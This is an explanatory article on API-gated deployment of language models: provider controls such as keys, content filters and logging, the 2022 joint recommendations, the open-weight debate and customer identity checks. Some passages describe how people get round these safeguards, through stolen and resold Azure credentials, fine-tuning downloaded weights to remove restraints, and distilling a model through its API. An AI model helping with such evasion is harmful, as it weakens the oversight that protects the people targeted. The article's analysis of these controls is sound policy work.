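# API-gated deployment of language models and the 2022 joint recommendations by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs

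## What an API lets a model's provider control

API-gated deployment means offering an artificial intelligence model only as a hosted service and using the resulting control to limit who uses the model and for what. The provider keeps the model on its own computers rather than distributing it, and outsiders' software sends it text and gets text back through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI began offering its language model GPT-3 this way in June 2020 and presented the arrangement partly as a safety measure. On 2 June 2022, OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published a page of recommendations for companies that provide language models. Their statement, the "Joint recommendation for language model deployment", appeared in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022).

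OpenAI, based in San Francisco, developed GPT-3 and later the chatbot ChatGPT. Its partner Microsoft supplied the computing cluster used to train GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) announced on 22 September of that year that Microsoft had licensed the model for use in its own products. Cohere, based in Toronto, makes its money by selling access to its models through an API. It signed a merger agreement with the German firm Aleph Alpha on 16 September 2026, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). AI21 Labs is an Israeli company. It announced in May 2026 that it would lay off 110 of its 180 staff and stop selling its language models, according to *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* (Globes, 2026).

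### Language models and GPT-3

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of existing text. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

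GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, most from web pages. Its predecessor, GPT-2, worked in much the same way but had 1.5 billion parameters.

The larger model also changed how people put such a program to work. The usual method had been fine-tuning: collect thousands of labelled examples of one task and train the model further on them, which changes its weights. With GPT-3 a person could describe the task in the prompt, which is the text that goes in, and add a few worked examples, leaving the weights as they were. Brown and colleagues tried this on passages with the last word missing. GPT-3 supplied the right word 76.2% of the time when it got the bare passage, and 86.4% of the time when the prompt opened with several solved examples in a fill-in-the-blank format.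 (A single example did worse than none, at 72.5%.)

Each prompt determines what a language model is used for. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop at which one participant concluded that nobody can list in advance all the uses and misuses of a model that accepts any input. A company selling such a model therefore cannot rely on testing it once for its intended use. But if the model runs on the company's own computers, every prompt passes through them, and the company can read it.

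### The path of one request

OpenAI (2020) described its API at launch as a "text in, text out" interface. In practice, people usually reach the model through another company's product. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes an early product from Viable, which used GPT-3 to summarise what customers wrote to a business.

Suppose an employee of an online shop opens Viable's product and asks what frustrates people about the checkout. Viable's software can use the shop's surveys, help-desk tickets, chat logs and reviews. It composes a prompt, presumably from the question and a selection of complaints. It has to select because GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, for the prompt and the answer together. The software then sends the prompt to OpenAI with an API key, a secret string that identifies Viable's account. OpenAI's computers check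 the key, run the model on the prompt and send back the completion, which is the text the model adds. Viable's software shows the employee a short summary: the checkout loads too slowly, and people want to edit their address and save more than one payment method.

OpenAI is the provider, Viable the customer and the shop's employee the end user. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) set out the same chain in a contract. They allow a customer to build the service into a "Customer Application" and offer that application to "End Users", and they incorporate OpenAI's usage policy, its published rules on permitted and forbidden uses. The word "user" blurs these roles. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) notes in a footnote that it may mean the developer or the person using the developer's product, depending on context.

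The provider controls who can use the model through accounts, since the API answers only requests with a valid key. It can also set token quotas, which limit the volume of text per key, and rate limits, which limit how fast requests can be sent with each key.

A provider can also insist on examining a customer's product before it opens to the public. It has to do this if it wants to know what end users can do, because very different products could run on the same model under the same kind of key. Viable's product, for example, invites questions about customer feedback, while a bare text box on a website would let anyone request anything. Some customers build very little and simply pass access on to others, which puts one more company between the provider and the actual use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, require such intermediaries to get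 approval beforehand, but do not require it for an ordinary application that merely contains a model.

The provider can stop a request before the model runs or withhold the completion afterwards. The usual tool is a content filter, a classifier that labels text so that software can block or flag it. The filter OpenAI offered in 2021 labeled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe.

A filter checks one text at a time, so it doesn't show which requests come from the same person. If ten thousand people use Viable's product, their requests all reach OpenAI under Viable's key and look like they come from one account. OpenAI's App Registration form, which customers had to fill in for a time, therefore made sending "end-user IDs" a condition of launching. An ID need not reveal a person's name, but it must stay the same for that person, so that the provider can trace a run of bad requests to one end user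 instead of blaming the whole product.

The provider can also store a log of how customers use the model, which helps it detect abuse that isn't visible in any single text. One glowing product review is harmless, and a filter has no grounds to block it. Four thousand from one account in a night are probably spam, but only somebody who keeps records can see that. People can read only a small part of the log. In March 2021 OpenAI reported that its API was generating 4.5 billion words a day, which would take about 37,500 people to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Software therefore has to search the traffic first and select what a person should review, and it can search only the text the provider still keeps. TechCrunch reported in *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* (2023) that from 1 March 2023 OpenAI kept API data for 30 days, with stricter options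 for some customers, and stopped training its models on that data unless the customer agreed. Customers had asked for better treatment of their data, and the 30-day limit protects their confidential text, but it also shortens the record in which a slow pattern of abuse might show up.

Finally, the provider can withdraw access by canceling a customer's API key. The customer's requests then fail, and whatever they built on the model stops working. When OpenAI launched its API, it promised to cut off anyone who used it for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

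All of these points of control come before the completion leaves the provider's computers. OpenAI could read the summary that went back to Viable, but it could not see what the shop did with it. This hardly matters for a summary of complaints, but it matters a good deal for a political message, because the same paragraph could end up in a student's notes or be posted under five hundred false names on a social network, and the provider would see identical text in both cases.

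### What changes when the weights are downloaded

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights would make a file of about 350 gigabytes, far too large for any single graphics processor of 2020 but small enough to copy onto an ordinary hard disk.

If Viable had its own copy of the weights, its software would send the shop's question to a machine that Viable owned or rented, and OpenAI would not see it. OpenAI could not cut off access by refusing an account or cancelling a key. It could ship a content filter with the weights, but the filter would be a separate program that Viable could leave switched off. OpenAI could write its usage policy into a licence and go to court over a breach, but it would have to discover the breach without seeing any traffic. Viable could also fine-tune its copy on examples it chose,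 undoing any restraint OpenAI had trained into the model.

A provider that discovers a fault in a hosted model can replace the model, and every customer gets the new version with the next request. If the weights have been published, the provider cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI made this point in 2020 when it wrote that access to an open-source model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". A company can host a model first and publish the weights later, but it cannot recall them after that.

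Participants in the workshop that Tamkin and colleagues summarised said OpenAI could constrain the use of GPT-3 "more easily" behind an API than if it released the model. They then asked who would get access, and why. That was a fair question, because these controls also affect customers. Whatever its reasons, the provider can read a customer's text, change the model underneath a finished product and shut the product off.

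### A short chronology

- **11 June 2020.** OpenAI launches its API as a private beta, open only to applicants it approves.
- **18 November 2021.** OpenAI (2021) announces the end of the waitlist; developers in supported countries can sign up and start at once.
- **3 March 2022.** OpenAI publishes its lessons from almost two years of running the service.
- **2 June 2022.** Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs publish the joint statement.
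- **9 November 2022.** OpenAI stops requiring customers to register their applications and says it will rely on monitoring, by software and by people, to find breaches.
- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which members of the public use directly, with no customer's application in between.
- **July 2023.** OpenAI, Microsoft and five other companies make voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it.

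### Two senses of "unenforceable"

A provider can enforce a rule on its customers only if it can detect breaches and stop them. Developers debated an example on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. Some products ask each end user to supply their own API key, and the developers were unsure whether OpenAI's rules allowed a product to store those keys. One thought a ban on storage would be "undetectable and unenforceable" because OpenAI cannot look inside a customer's server. Another had pointed out that OpenAI would notice a single internet address sending requests under many different keys and could cancel those keys. Both were right, since OpenAI can see the requests a product sends but not the keys stored on its server. In general, a provider can enforce a rule roughly to the extent that breaking it leaves a trace in API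 traffic.

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published voluntary principles in June 2022 "in hopes that other LLM providers may learn from and adopt them" (LLM stands for large language model). They advised providers to build systems that enforce usage rules, which "may include" rate limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring. The three companies appointed no one to check whether providers, including themselves, followed this advice, and they set no deadline or penalty.

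A company's ability to enforce a usage policy is separate from any obligation to have or enforce one. A law could fine the developer of an open-weight model for not publishing a usage policy, but a developer that published one would still have no way to stop a downloader from ignoring it. An API provider with full logs and the power to cancel any key may leave both unused, and nothing in the joint recommendations would oblige it to act.

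## Choosing a hosted service instead of releasing the model

In a Q&A published when it launched its API in June 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for not open-sourcing its models instead. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used them, but an API might make them accessible to smaller businesses. OpenAI could also respond to misuse more easily if the model stayed on its own computers.

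The cost of running a large model is a good reason to offer an API, but not to withhold the weights, because a developer can offer an API and publish the weights too. Jack Clark (2021) reported in *Import AI 253*, an issue of his newsletter, that EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, had published its model GPT-J and opened a public API to it. The wish for revenue is a reason to withhold the weights, since anyone who has them could sell a competing service, but only the point about misuse concerns safety.

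### The argument from reversibility

OpenAI put that point in two sentences. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose language model, so some harmful uses will come to light only after release.
2. If the developer hosts the model, it can narrow access when that happens.
3. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot.
4. A developer who is unsure should therefore host the model and broaden access over time.

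The argument requires only that nobody could be sure GPT-3 was safe, not that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's previous approach offered less protection. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, which gave it time to look for misuse but no way to withdraw the model once the largest version was out.

However, the power to restrict access prevents harm only if the provider notices the misuse, is willing to act on it even if it loses revenue, and has no equally good rival the abuser can switch to. The share of misuse prevented is the product of the rates at which these conditions are met, so it is zero if any one of them is never met. In a hypothetical case where a provider notices half of all misuse, acts on four fifths of what it notices, and half of the people it cuts off have nowhere else to go, it prevents a fifth of the misuse (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2).

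A host can clearly notice misuse more easily than a publisher can, though customers can make this harder by sharing accounts. OpenAI (2024) gave an example in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that had asked for views on open-weight models. OpenAI and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI said it could not have done this if the groups had been running downloaded weights. That seems right, but the example covers only the groups that OpenAI caught and doesn't show what they used next.

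There is less evidence about whether providers are willing to act. Abusive traffic brings in revenue, which gives them a financial reason not to block it. OpenAI limited its sales in 2020 by starting with a private beta and letting only approved applications go live, but a company with a new and expensive service might have rationed access anyway. OpenAI presumably lost very little revenue by cutting off a few hacking groups. A better test would be whether a provider would act against a large paying customer whose product was lawful and popular but harmful.

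Whether an abuser can find an equally good model elsewhere is easier to check, because several groups set out to build one.

### Open copies of GPT-3

EleutherAI began in July 2020, a month after the API launched, as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Its first GPT-3-style model, GPT-Neo, came out in March 2021, according to InfoQ (2021). Meta and the international research collaboration BigScience produced models of GPT-3's full size in 2022.

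| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Early 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Later in 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone, under a licence with use restrictions |

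GPT-J was about as good as Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3 that OpenAI also offered through its API. On a test of supplying a passage's missing last word, EleutherAI's documentation, *GPT-J 6B*, reports scores of 69.7% for GPT-J, 69.3% for Curie and 76.2% for the largest GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, GPT-J scored 66.1% and the largest GPT-3 78.9%. EleutherAI warned that scores from different test set-ups might not be directly comparable. Training GPT-J took about a twentieth of the computation used to train the largest GPT-3. So within a year of the API's launch, a customer OpenAI had cut off could download a fair substitute for Curie, but not for the largest GPT-3.

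In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to replicate GPT-3. Their full model, OPT-175B, roughly equalled GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard language tasks when neither was given worked examples. Meta put the versions with up to 66 billion parameters online, but gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers who asked for them, under a non-commercial licence. Zhang and colleagues judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment". OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did, and they had chosen not to apply measures against this because they were replicating GPT-3.

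BigScience published the weights of its model, BLOOM, so people could use it without requesting access. The Responsible AI License sets conditions on that use. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which more than 1,200 people registered to join. It used a French public supercomputer to train the model on text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

At full size, OpenAI was about two years ahead of anything an outsider could obtain. During that time, the reversibility argument was fairly sound with regard to rivals. It remained so a little longer in practice, because the copies had caught up with the GPT-3 of 2020, while OpenAI had since developed InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. OPT-175B followed instructions poorly. Given a direct instruction, it tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying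 it out. It was also hard to run, since its weights would fill more than four of the 80-gigabyte processors on which Meta trained it. The expense that OpenAI gave as a reason for offering an API would also have kept many abusers from using the weights, at least until hardware became cheaper or someone else hosted the model for them.

### The case for open weights

EleutherAI explained its reasons in the post *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which was online by June 2021. It did not dismiss the danger, but its main argument was that some safety research is possible only with the weights. To learn how a model arrives at its output, researchers have to examine the calculations inside it, and an API that returns text doesn't show them. Small models are a poor substitute because some abilities appear only in large ones. EleutherAI thought that models of GPT-3's size were useful to study and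 clearly not catastrophic, so researchers should study them before anyone built something worse. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

Despite their different practices, EleutherAI and OpenAI both thought that a sufficiently unpredictable model should stay private. They disagreed about whether GPT-3 was such a model and how much anyone gained by withholding it.

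EleutherAI wrote that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that a simple recipe worked if one spent enough on it. EleutherAI could already list half a dozen models from companies and institutes that were acquiring the same capabilities. It also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and those actors can afford to train a model or obtain one. If this is correct, an API mostly stops the people who would have done the least damage. Gating a model also costs a large company "little to nothing" and lets it claim a contribution to safety, which EleutherAI called security theatre. It thought society should learn to cope with machine-written text as it had with Photoshop.

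These percentages are guesses. They are plausible for sabotage or state propaganda, but less so for spam and harassment, where the harm from many minor offenders adds up. EleutherAI also wrote that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, "just about anyone can". But its own largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, and the full-size copies needed Meta's hardware or a national supercomputer. Clark noticed how much GPT-J relied on computing time from Google and wondered whether Google wanted these models to spread. Replication was probably inevitable, but it took time and depended on a few rich backers.

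The research argument has held up better. Zhang and colleagues compared how well OPT-175B and the GPT-3 model behind OpenAI's API recognised racist and sexist statements. In one version of the test, OPT-175B scored 0.759 and GPT-3 only 0.354, where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues could only guess why. OPT-175B was trained on a great deal of unmoderated social media, which might have helped, or OpenAI might have added safety controls to the API that changed the answers. Outsiders could not determine the cause without access to GPT-3 itself, and the same problem affects anyone trying to measure a hosted model's faults.

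Le Scao and colleagues also objected that most researchers were shut out of building large models, because few organisations could afford to train them and most of those kept their models private. They argued that one result was models trained mainly on English text. An API can let people outside those organisations use a model, but it gives them no say in what the model is trained on.

### Structured access and the gradient of release

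Toby Shevlane (2022) generalized OpenAI's approach in *Structured access* and gave it that name. Under structured access, a developer lets people interact with an AI system at arm's length instead of distributing it. This takes two kinds of controls. Use controls, such as account checks and content filters, limit what people can do with the system. Reproduction controls keep people from copying or altering the system to escape those limits.

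Shevlane's reasoning resembles OpenAI's, but he was also arguing against secrecy. He wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while preserving access to those that people can use safely, and a developer that keeps its model entirely private prevents that access. He also responded to the objection that structured access centralises power. This objection is hard to eliminate because somebody has to control access, though outsiders could hold them accountable. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, later studied the narrower question of how much access outside researchers need.

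Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected to treating the choice as one between open and closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher is an example.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases the system in steps, as with GPT-2.
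- **Hosted:** people use the system through the developer's own interface, as with ChatGPT.
- **Cloud-based or API:** outside software can query the model, and sometimes fine-tune it. GPT-3 was released this way.
- **Downloadable:** people can get the weights but not every other component, such as the training data.
- **Fully open:** everything is available, as with GPT-J and BLOOM.

Each step down this list makes the system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but makes its risks harder for the developer to control. Developers decide separately whether to screen the people who get access. Meta, for instance, made OPT-175B downloadable but chose who could download it.

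Solaiman's case for openness is largely about power. A company that decides who may use a model and which outputs count as unacceptable imposes its judgment on people in other countries and cultures. If few people take part in development, the system is also more likely to work badly for those left out. She doesn't conclude that every model should be open, because openness also helps people with bad intentions.

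Solaiman also gives examples of how restrictions on access can fail. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Researchers who receive weights may pass them to colleagues. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the GPT-3 models in its API, but EleutherAI worked them out by testing the models from outside. Solaiman notes that under licences like BLOOM's, the owner has to pursue violators itself, at some expense.

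### The choice since 2024

In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI repeated two of its 2020 reasons, revenue and the response to misuse, but left out the cost of running the models. It also acknowledged that published weights had helped academics study the insides of models and had let people adapt models and run them on their own devices. It called both open-weight and hosted releases "tools for achieving beneficial AI". Because a malicious user can fine-tune published weights, OpenAI recommended that developers of open-weight models do an extra test before release, fine-tuning the model themselves to see how dangerous it becomes.

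In August 2025 OpenAI published weights again, for the language models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It released GPT-5 the same month, but only as a hosted service. This choice doesn't show whether reversibility or revenue mattered more to OpenAI. A company guided by the reversibility argument would publish the models it feels sure about and host the one it doesn't, while a company guided by revenue would give away the weaker models and sell the stronger one.

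By then many other developers offered open-weight models, and the gap with closed models had narrowed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to compare them. It estimated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. That is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

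The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, includes an estimate from 16 October 2026 that open models, led by GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. For misuse, this figure matters more than the general one. Neither is strictly comparable with the two years it took to copy GPT-3, because that was the lag for one model, not an average. Still, a hacker whom a provider cuts off today can probably expect to download an equally capable model within about half a year.

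Hosting a model thus delays misuse more than it prevents it. OpenAI came close to accepting this in 2024, when it wrote that the frontier capabilities of the time "will eventually proliferate widely". It suggested that a developer with a dangerous model could limit access and warn the operators of critical infrastructure, so that they could prepare before others had the same capability. On this view, the value of a six-month lead depends on how well defenders use the time to prepare.

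### Copying a model through its API

The lead also depends on whether people can use the API to copy the model. They can do this without stealing the weights, by sending the model a large number of prompts and training another model on the answers until it responds in a similar way. Engineers call this distillation. The copy is usually imperfect, but it runs on the copier's own hardware and has only the safeguards the copier chooses to give it.

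On 21 October 2026 OpenAI announced a change to its usage policy, effective from 20 November, that spells out its restrictions on using its models to develop competing ones. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to produce training material for models intended as substitutes for OpenAI's own. The ban extends to scoring or ranking another model's answers, selecting its training data and building the tasks used to train it. It applies even to people who do this work for someone else and never train a model themselves. Within those limits, customers may still use OpenAI's models for research, evaluating other models and developing products, and a contract with OpenAI may allow further exceptions.

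OpenAI justifies the clause on safety grounds, saying that training on its outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". This is true, and Shevlane's reproduction controls address the same problem. But the ban applies to models that would compete with OpenAI's, whether or not they are dangerous, so it protects revenue at least as directly as it protects the public. It covers a rival with excellent safeguards but may not cover a risky model that doesn't compete with OpenAI's products.

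OpenAI can enforce this policy only in part. A customer who generates millions of training examples leaves a pattern in the traffic, and OpenAI can close the account. But the policy also covers answers that a customer collects through ordinary use of a product and only later supplies for training, and OpenAI cannot detect that later decision through the API. By then the answers are stored outside OpenAI's systems, and it cannot recall them, just as it could not recall published weights.

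## Deciding who may have an account

A provider that hosts its model has to decide who gets an API key. It can screen customers by checking who they are before they send a first prompt, or screen products by reviewing what customers have built before the public can use it. A customer may pass one check and fail the other. A reputable bank, for example, may build a careless chatbot. OpenAI did both from 2020, but it stopped screening customers much sooner than it stopped reviewing products.

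### The GPT-3 waitlist

To join the private beta, developers filled in a form about their background and their reasons for wanting access. ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reports that OpenAI vetted applicants by hand. The waitlist soon held tens of thousands of people, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, and OpenAI admitted them in batches and watched what they did.

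A waitlist lets a provider refuse people and keeps the number of users small enough to supervise. OpenAI emphasised the second purpose in its lessons of March 2022, which listed "starting with a small user base" among its deployment strategies. VentureBeat reported that by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were already using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, so vetting by hand presumably meant little more than reading the application form.

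OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021. From then on a developer needed only to submit an email address, according to *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021). Cancelling a key became a weaker penalty, since anyone can get another email address. OpenAI credited better safeguards for the end of the waitlist: newer models followed instructions more closely, developers could use a free content filter, and OpenAI reviewed applications before launch and monitored for misuse. It later added that it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. Most of these safeguards work after a customer has an account, so OpenAI was relying on later checks to replace the one at sign-up.

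OpenAI still screened customers by country, accepting sign-ups only from a list of supported countries that left out Cuba, Iran and Russia, among others. In AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released*, the analyst James Kobielus noted that the excluded countries included several known sponsors of terrorism, but that OpenAI had not explained how it chose them. He asked who would decide to remove a country from the supported list if developers there abused the API with their government's backing. Screening by country is also crude, since it shuts out every honest developer who lives in an excluded country.

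### Registration for Azure OpenAI Service

Microsoft started with a much stricter policy the same month, November 2021, when it announced Azure OpenAI Service. The service offered GPT-3 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, with private networking and other features that some companies had found missing from OpenAI's own API. Microsoft admitted only customers it had invited, and chose those with "well-defined use cases". Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI for Azure AI, explained why in Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*. The models had learned from internet text containing vulgar language, stereotypes and personal information, so business customers needed safeguards, and Microsoft wanted to see how its safeguards worked with a few customers before admitting more.

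Microsoft let other companies apply from May 2022, according to Weights & Biases' *Microsoft Expands Azure OpenAI Service Availability*. It declared the service generally available in January 2023, but developers still had to apply and describe their intended use before Microsoft gave them access.

Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* describes how customers applied for access. A customer filled in a registration form, selecting the models it wanted and then every intended use from a list that depended on those models. It had to attest that the selection was complete. It could use the service only for those purposes and had to submit another form to add one. Microsoft accepted only enterprise customers and partners, at its sole discretion, and could ask them to verify the information again later.

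Azure OpenAI was one of Microsoft's Limited Access services, which are open only to customers who register and whom Microsoft finds eligible. Microsoft required customers for these services to be "managed", meaning that they worked directly with a Microsoft account team. It rejected forms sent from personal email addresses and promised an answer within 5 to 10 business days. A company could not ask to become a managed customer, but it could still submit the form, and Microsoft would contact it about any programme that might make it eligible. A customer whose intended use was not listed could only send feedback asking Microsoft to add it.

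Microsoft was still mainly screening customers, because it judged a company and its declared plans rather than finished software. But the list of permitted uses partly served the purpose of a product review, before the customer had spent money on building anything.

A customer that wanted to change Microsoft's content filters or abuse monitoring had to apply separately and meet further conditions. Abuse monitoring can involve Microsoft's staff reading prompts and completions, which some customers, such as hospitals or law firms, may be unable to allow. Microsoft warned that it might detect abuse less accurately without human review. It therefore checked these customers more closely at the start and supervised them less afterwards. Microsoft did not grant every request. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) asked for help because Microsoft had refused to remove filters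 that were too strict for their product.

Microsoft dropped the general registration requirement in the summer of 2024. On 21 July, in the support forum thread *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working* (shitrit, 2024), an employee was still directing a customer to the application. On 24 September, another customer quoted a statement in Microsoft's documentation that "all Azure customers are eligible". When Efff dd (2025) asked in *OpenAI per Subscription* in February whether the form had been removed, a volunteer moderator confirmed that it had.

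Meanwhile, Microsoft had begun to require registration for particular models. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models*, customers had to register for o1-preview and o1-mini, both dated 12 September 2024. These were OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. Microsoft also required registration for o1 in December 2024, a model that operates a computer in March 2025, an image generator in April and GPT-5 in August, but not for the smaller GPT-5 models. Customers already approved for GPT-5 automatically got access to the programming model gpt-5-codex, but approval for another model did not extend to the computer-operating model.

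In 2026, an Azure customer needs to register only to use models that Microsoft designates as Limited Access, to turn the content filters (now called guardrails) partly or fully off, or to modify abuse monitoring. Any customer may adjust how severe a text must be before the filters act on it, but only managed customers or members of an eligible programme can still get permission to turn the filters off. Azure's separate cloud for the US government was slower to change. A 2025 copy of Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* still required customers to register every use.

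### What each company could learn, and whom it left out

Between November 2021 and the summer of 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft offered many of the same models under very different conditions. At sign-up, OpenAI might know little more than a customer's email address and country. Microsoft knew the company's name, had staff who dealt with it, and held a signed statement of how it intended to use the models. The statement was only a promise, but Microsoft could compare it with the company's traffic. If a company registered to summarise customer complaints and then sent thousands of prompts for political slogans, Microsoft could see the mismatch without judging whether the slogans were harmful.

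Microsoft's policy effectively excluded hobbyists and made access difficult for small firms with no contact at Microsoft. Some did get access, including the startup Moveworks, which Microsoft mentioned alongside the accounting firm KPMG when it announced general availability. Excluding individuals probably did Microsoft little harm, because it had designed the service for enterprises. OpenAI wanted independent developers as customers, and a slow queue delayed their access.

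Azure's strict registration benefited Microsoft and its customers more than the public. People Microsoft turned away could usually sign up with OpenAI the same day and use a similar GPT-3 model, so the public lost little protection when Microsoft abolished the general registration form in 2024.

### Stolen and resold access

The API accepts requests from anyone who has the key, however carefully the provider screens the account holder. Customers lend keys to friends, employees leave with them, and developers publish them by accident. Jason Rohrer's chatbot site Project December, for example, relied at first on a borrowed credential.

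Microsoft discovered a larger case in late July 2024, in which people used the stolen credentials of paying Azure OpenAI customers to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft still required registration at that time, so the accounts presumably belonged to companies it had approved. The screening may have worked well on those companies, but it didn't cover the strangers who obtained their credentials.

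In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and alleges that its members resold the access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. In an amended complaint of 27 February 2025, Microsoft (2025) sought damages and further court orders and named four defendants, whom it placed in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names, and it was preparing criminal referrals. This account rests on Microsoft's allegations and early court orders, not on trial findings.

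Microsoft judged that the lawsuit had disrupted the group and would deter others. As evidence, it cited online messages in which people speculated about the defendants' names, and emails in which suspected members blamed one another. These show that the suit alarmed people, but not that they stopped reselling access. Someone who emailed Microsoft's lawyers anonymously claimed that a single resale service had more than 3,500 users. If that figure is roughly right, most of the people misusing the accounts had little to fear from a case against ten defendants.

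Hosting the models let Microsoft discover the misuse. It also had a legal claim, because the defendants had allegedly broken into its computers. But Microsoft sued almost five months after the discovery, and a company with fewer lawyers might not have sued at all.

### Identity checks for the newest models

OpenAI returned to screening customers in April 2025, when it introduced a Verified Organization status. Developers who wanted certain advanced models would need to present a government-issued ID from a supported country, Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. OpenAI said it did this because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI may soon require a verified ID to access future AI models*.

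Identity documents are mainly useful for making bans last. A person who has lost an account can quickly create a new email address but can't easily get a new passport, and OpenAI limited how many organisations one document could verify. That limit also makes it harder for one person to spread suspicious requests over many accounts. A provider can learn very little from an identity document about what somebody plans to do.

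By August 2026, OpenAI's checks were more extensive. Its *API Organization Verification* distinguishes identity verification of a person from business verification of a company, and some products require both. A company supplies its legal name and address, may have to give a tax or registration number, and describes its activities or its intended use of OpenAI. This last requirement brings back a question from the 2020 beta form, but OpenAI may now also check the company's details against official records. A person needs an original, physical identity document and sometimes a selfie to compare with its photograph. OpenAI refuses scans, screenshots and digital copies, presumably because they are easier to forge. These measures make it harder to use a false identity, but they can't stop someone from verifying an account and then letting another person use it.

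These checks also block honest customers. In a forum thread titled *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, the developer murillobrand had verified a personal account, then failed to verify a business account that was older than ChatGPT. The developer was told to use an identity document that had not already verified another organisation, or wait 90 days. The limit on reusing a document had worked as written, but it blocked someone with ordinary reasons to verify both accounts. An applicant in *Requesting Staff Assistance* blamed a language mismatch in the software that read their document. Support replied that it could neither reset the process nor allow a second attempt. OpenAI has since said that some applicants may be able to retry or appeal, but that nobody can manually override a result. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had and are denied only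 what requires verification.

If few applicants are dishonest, even a fairly accurate check can refuse far more honest people than dishonest ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants intend serious harm, and a check stops 8 of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. The provider turns away about 500 honest applicants to stop eight dishonest ones. That may be justified if the eight wanted to break into hospital computer systems, but not if they wanted to write spam. Providers therefore have a reason to reserve strict screening for the models that can do the most damage, which is roughly what OpenAI and Microsoft now do.

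### Trusted access for cybersecurity

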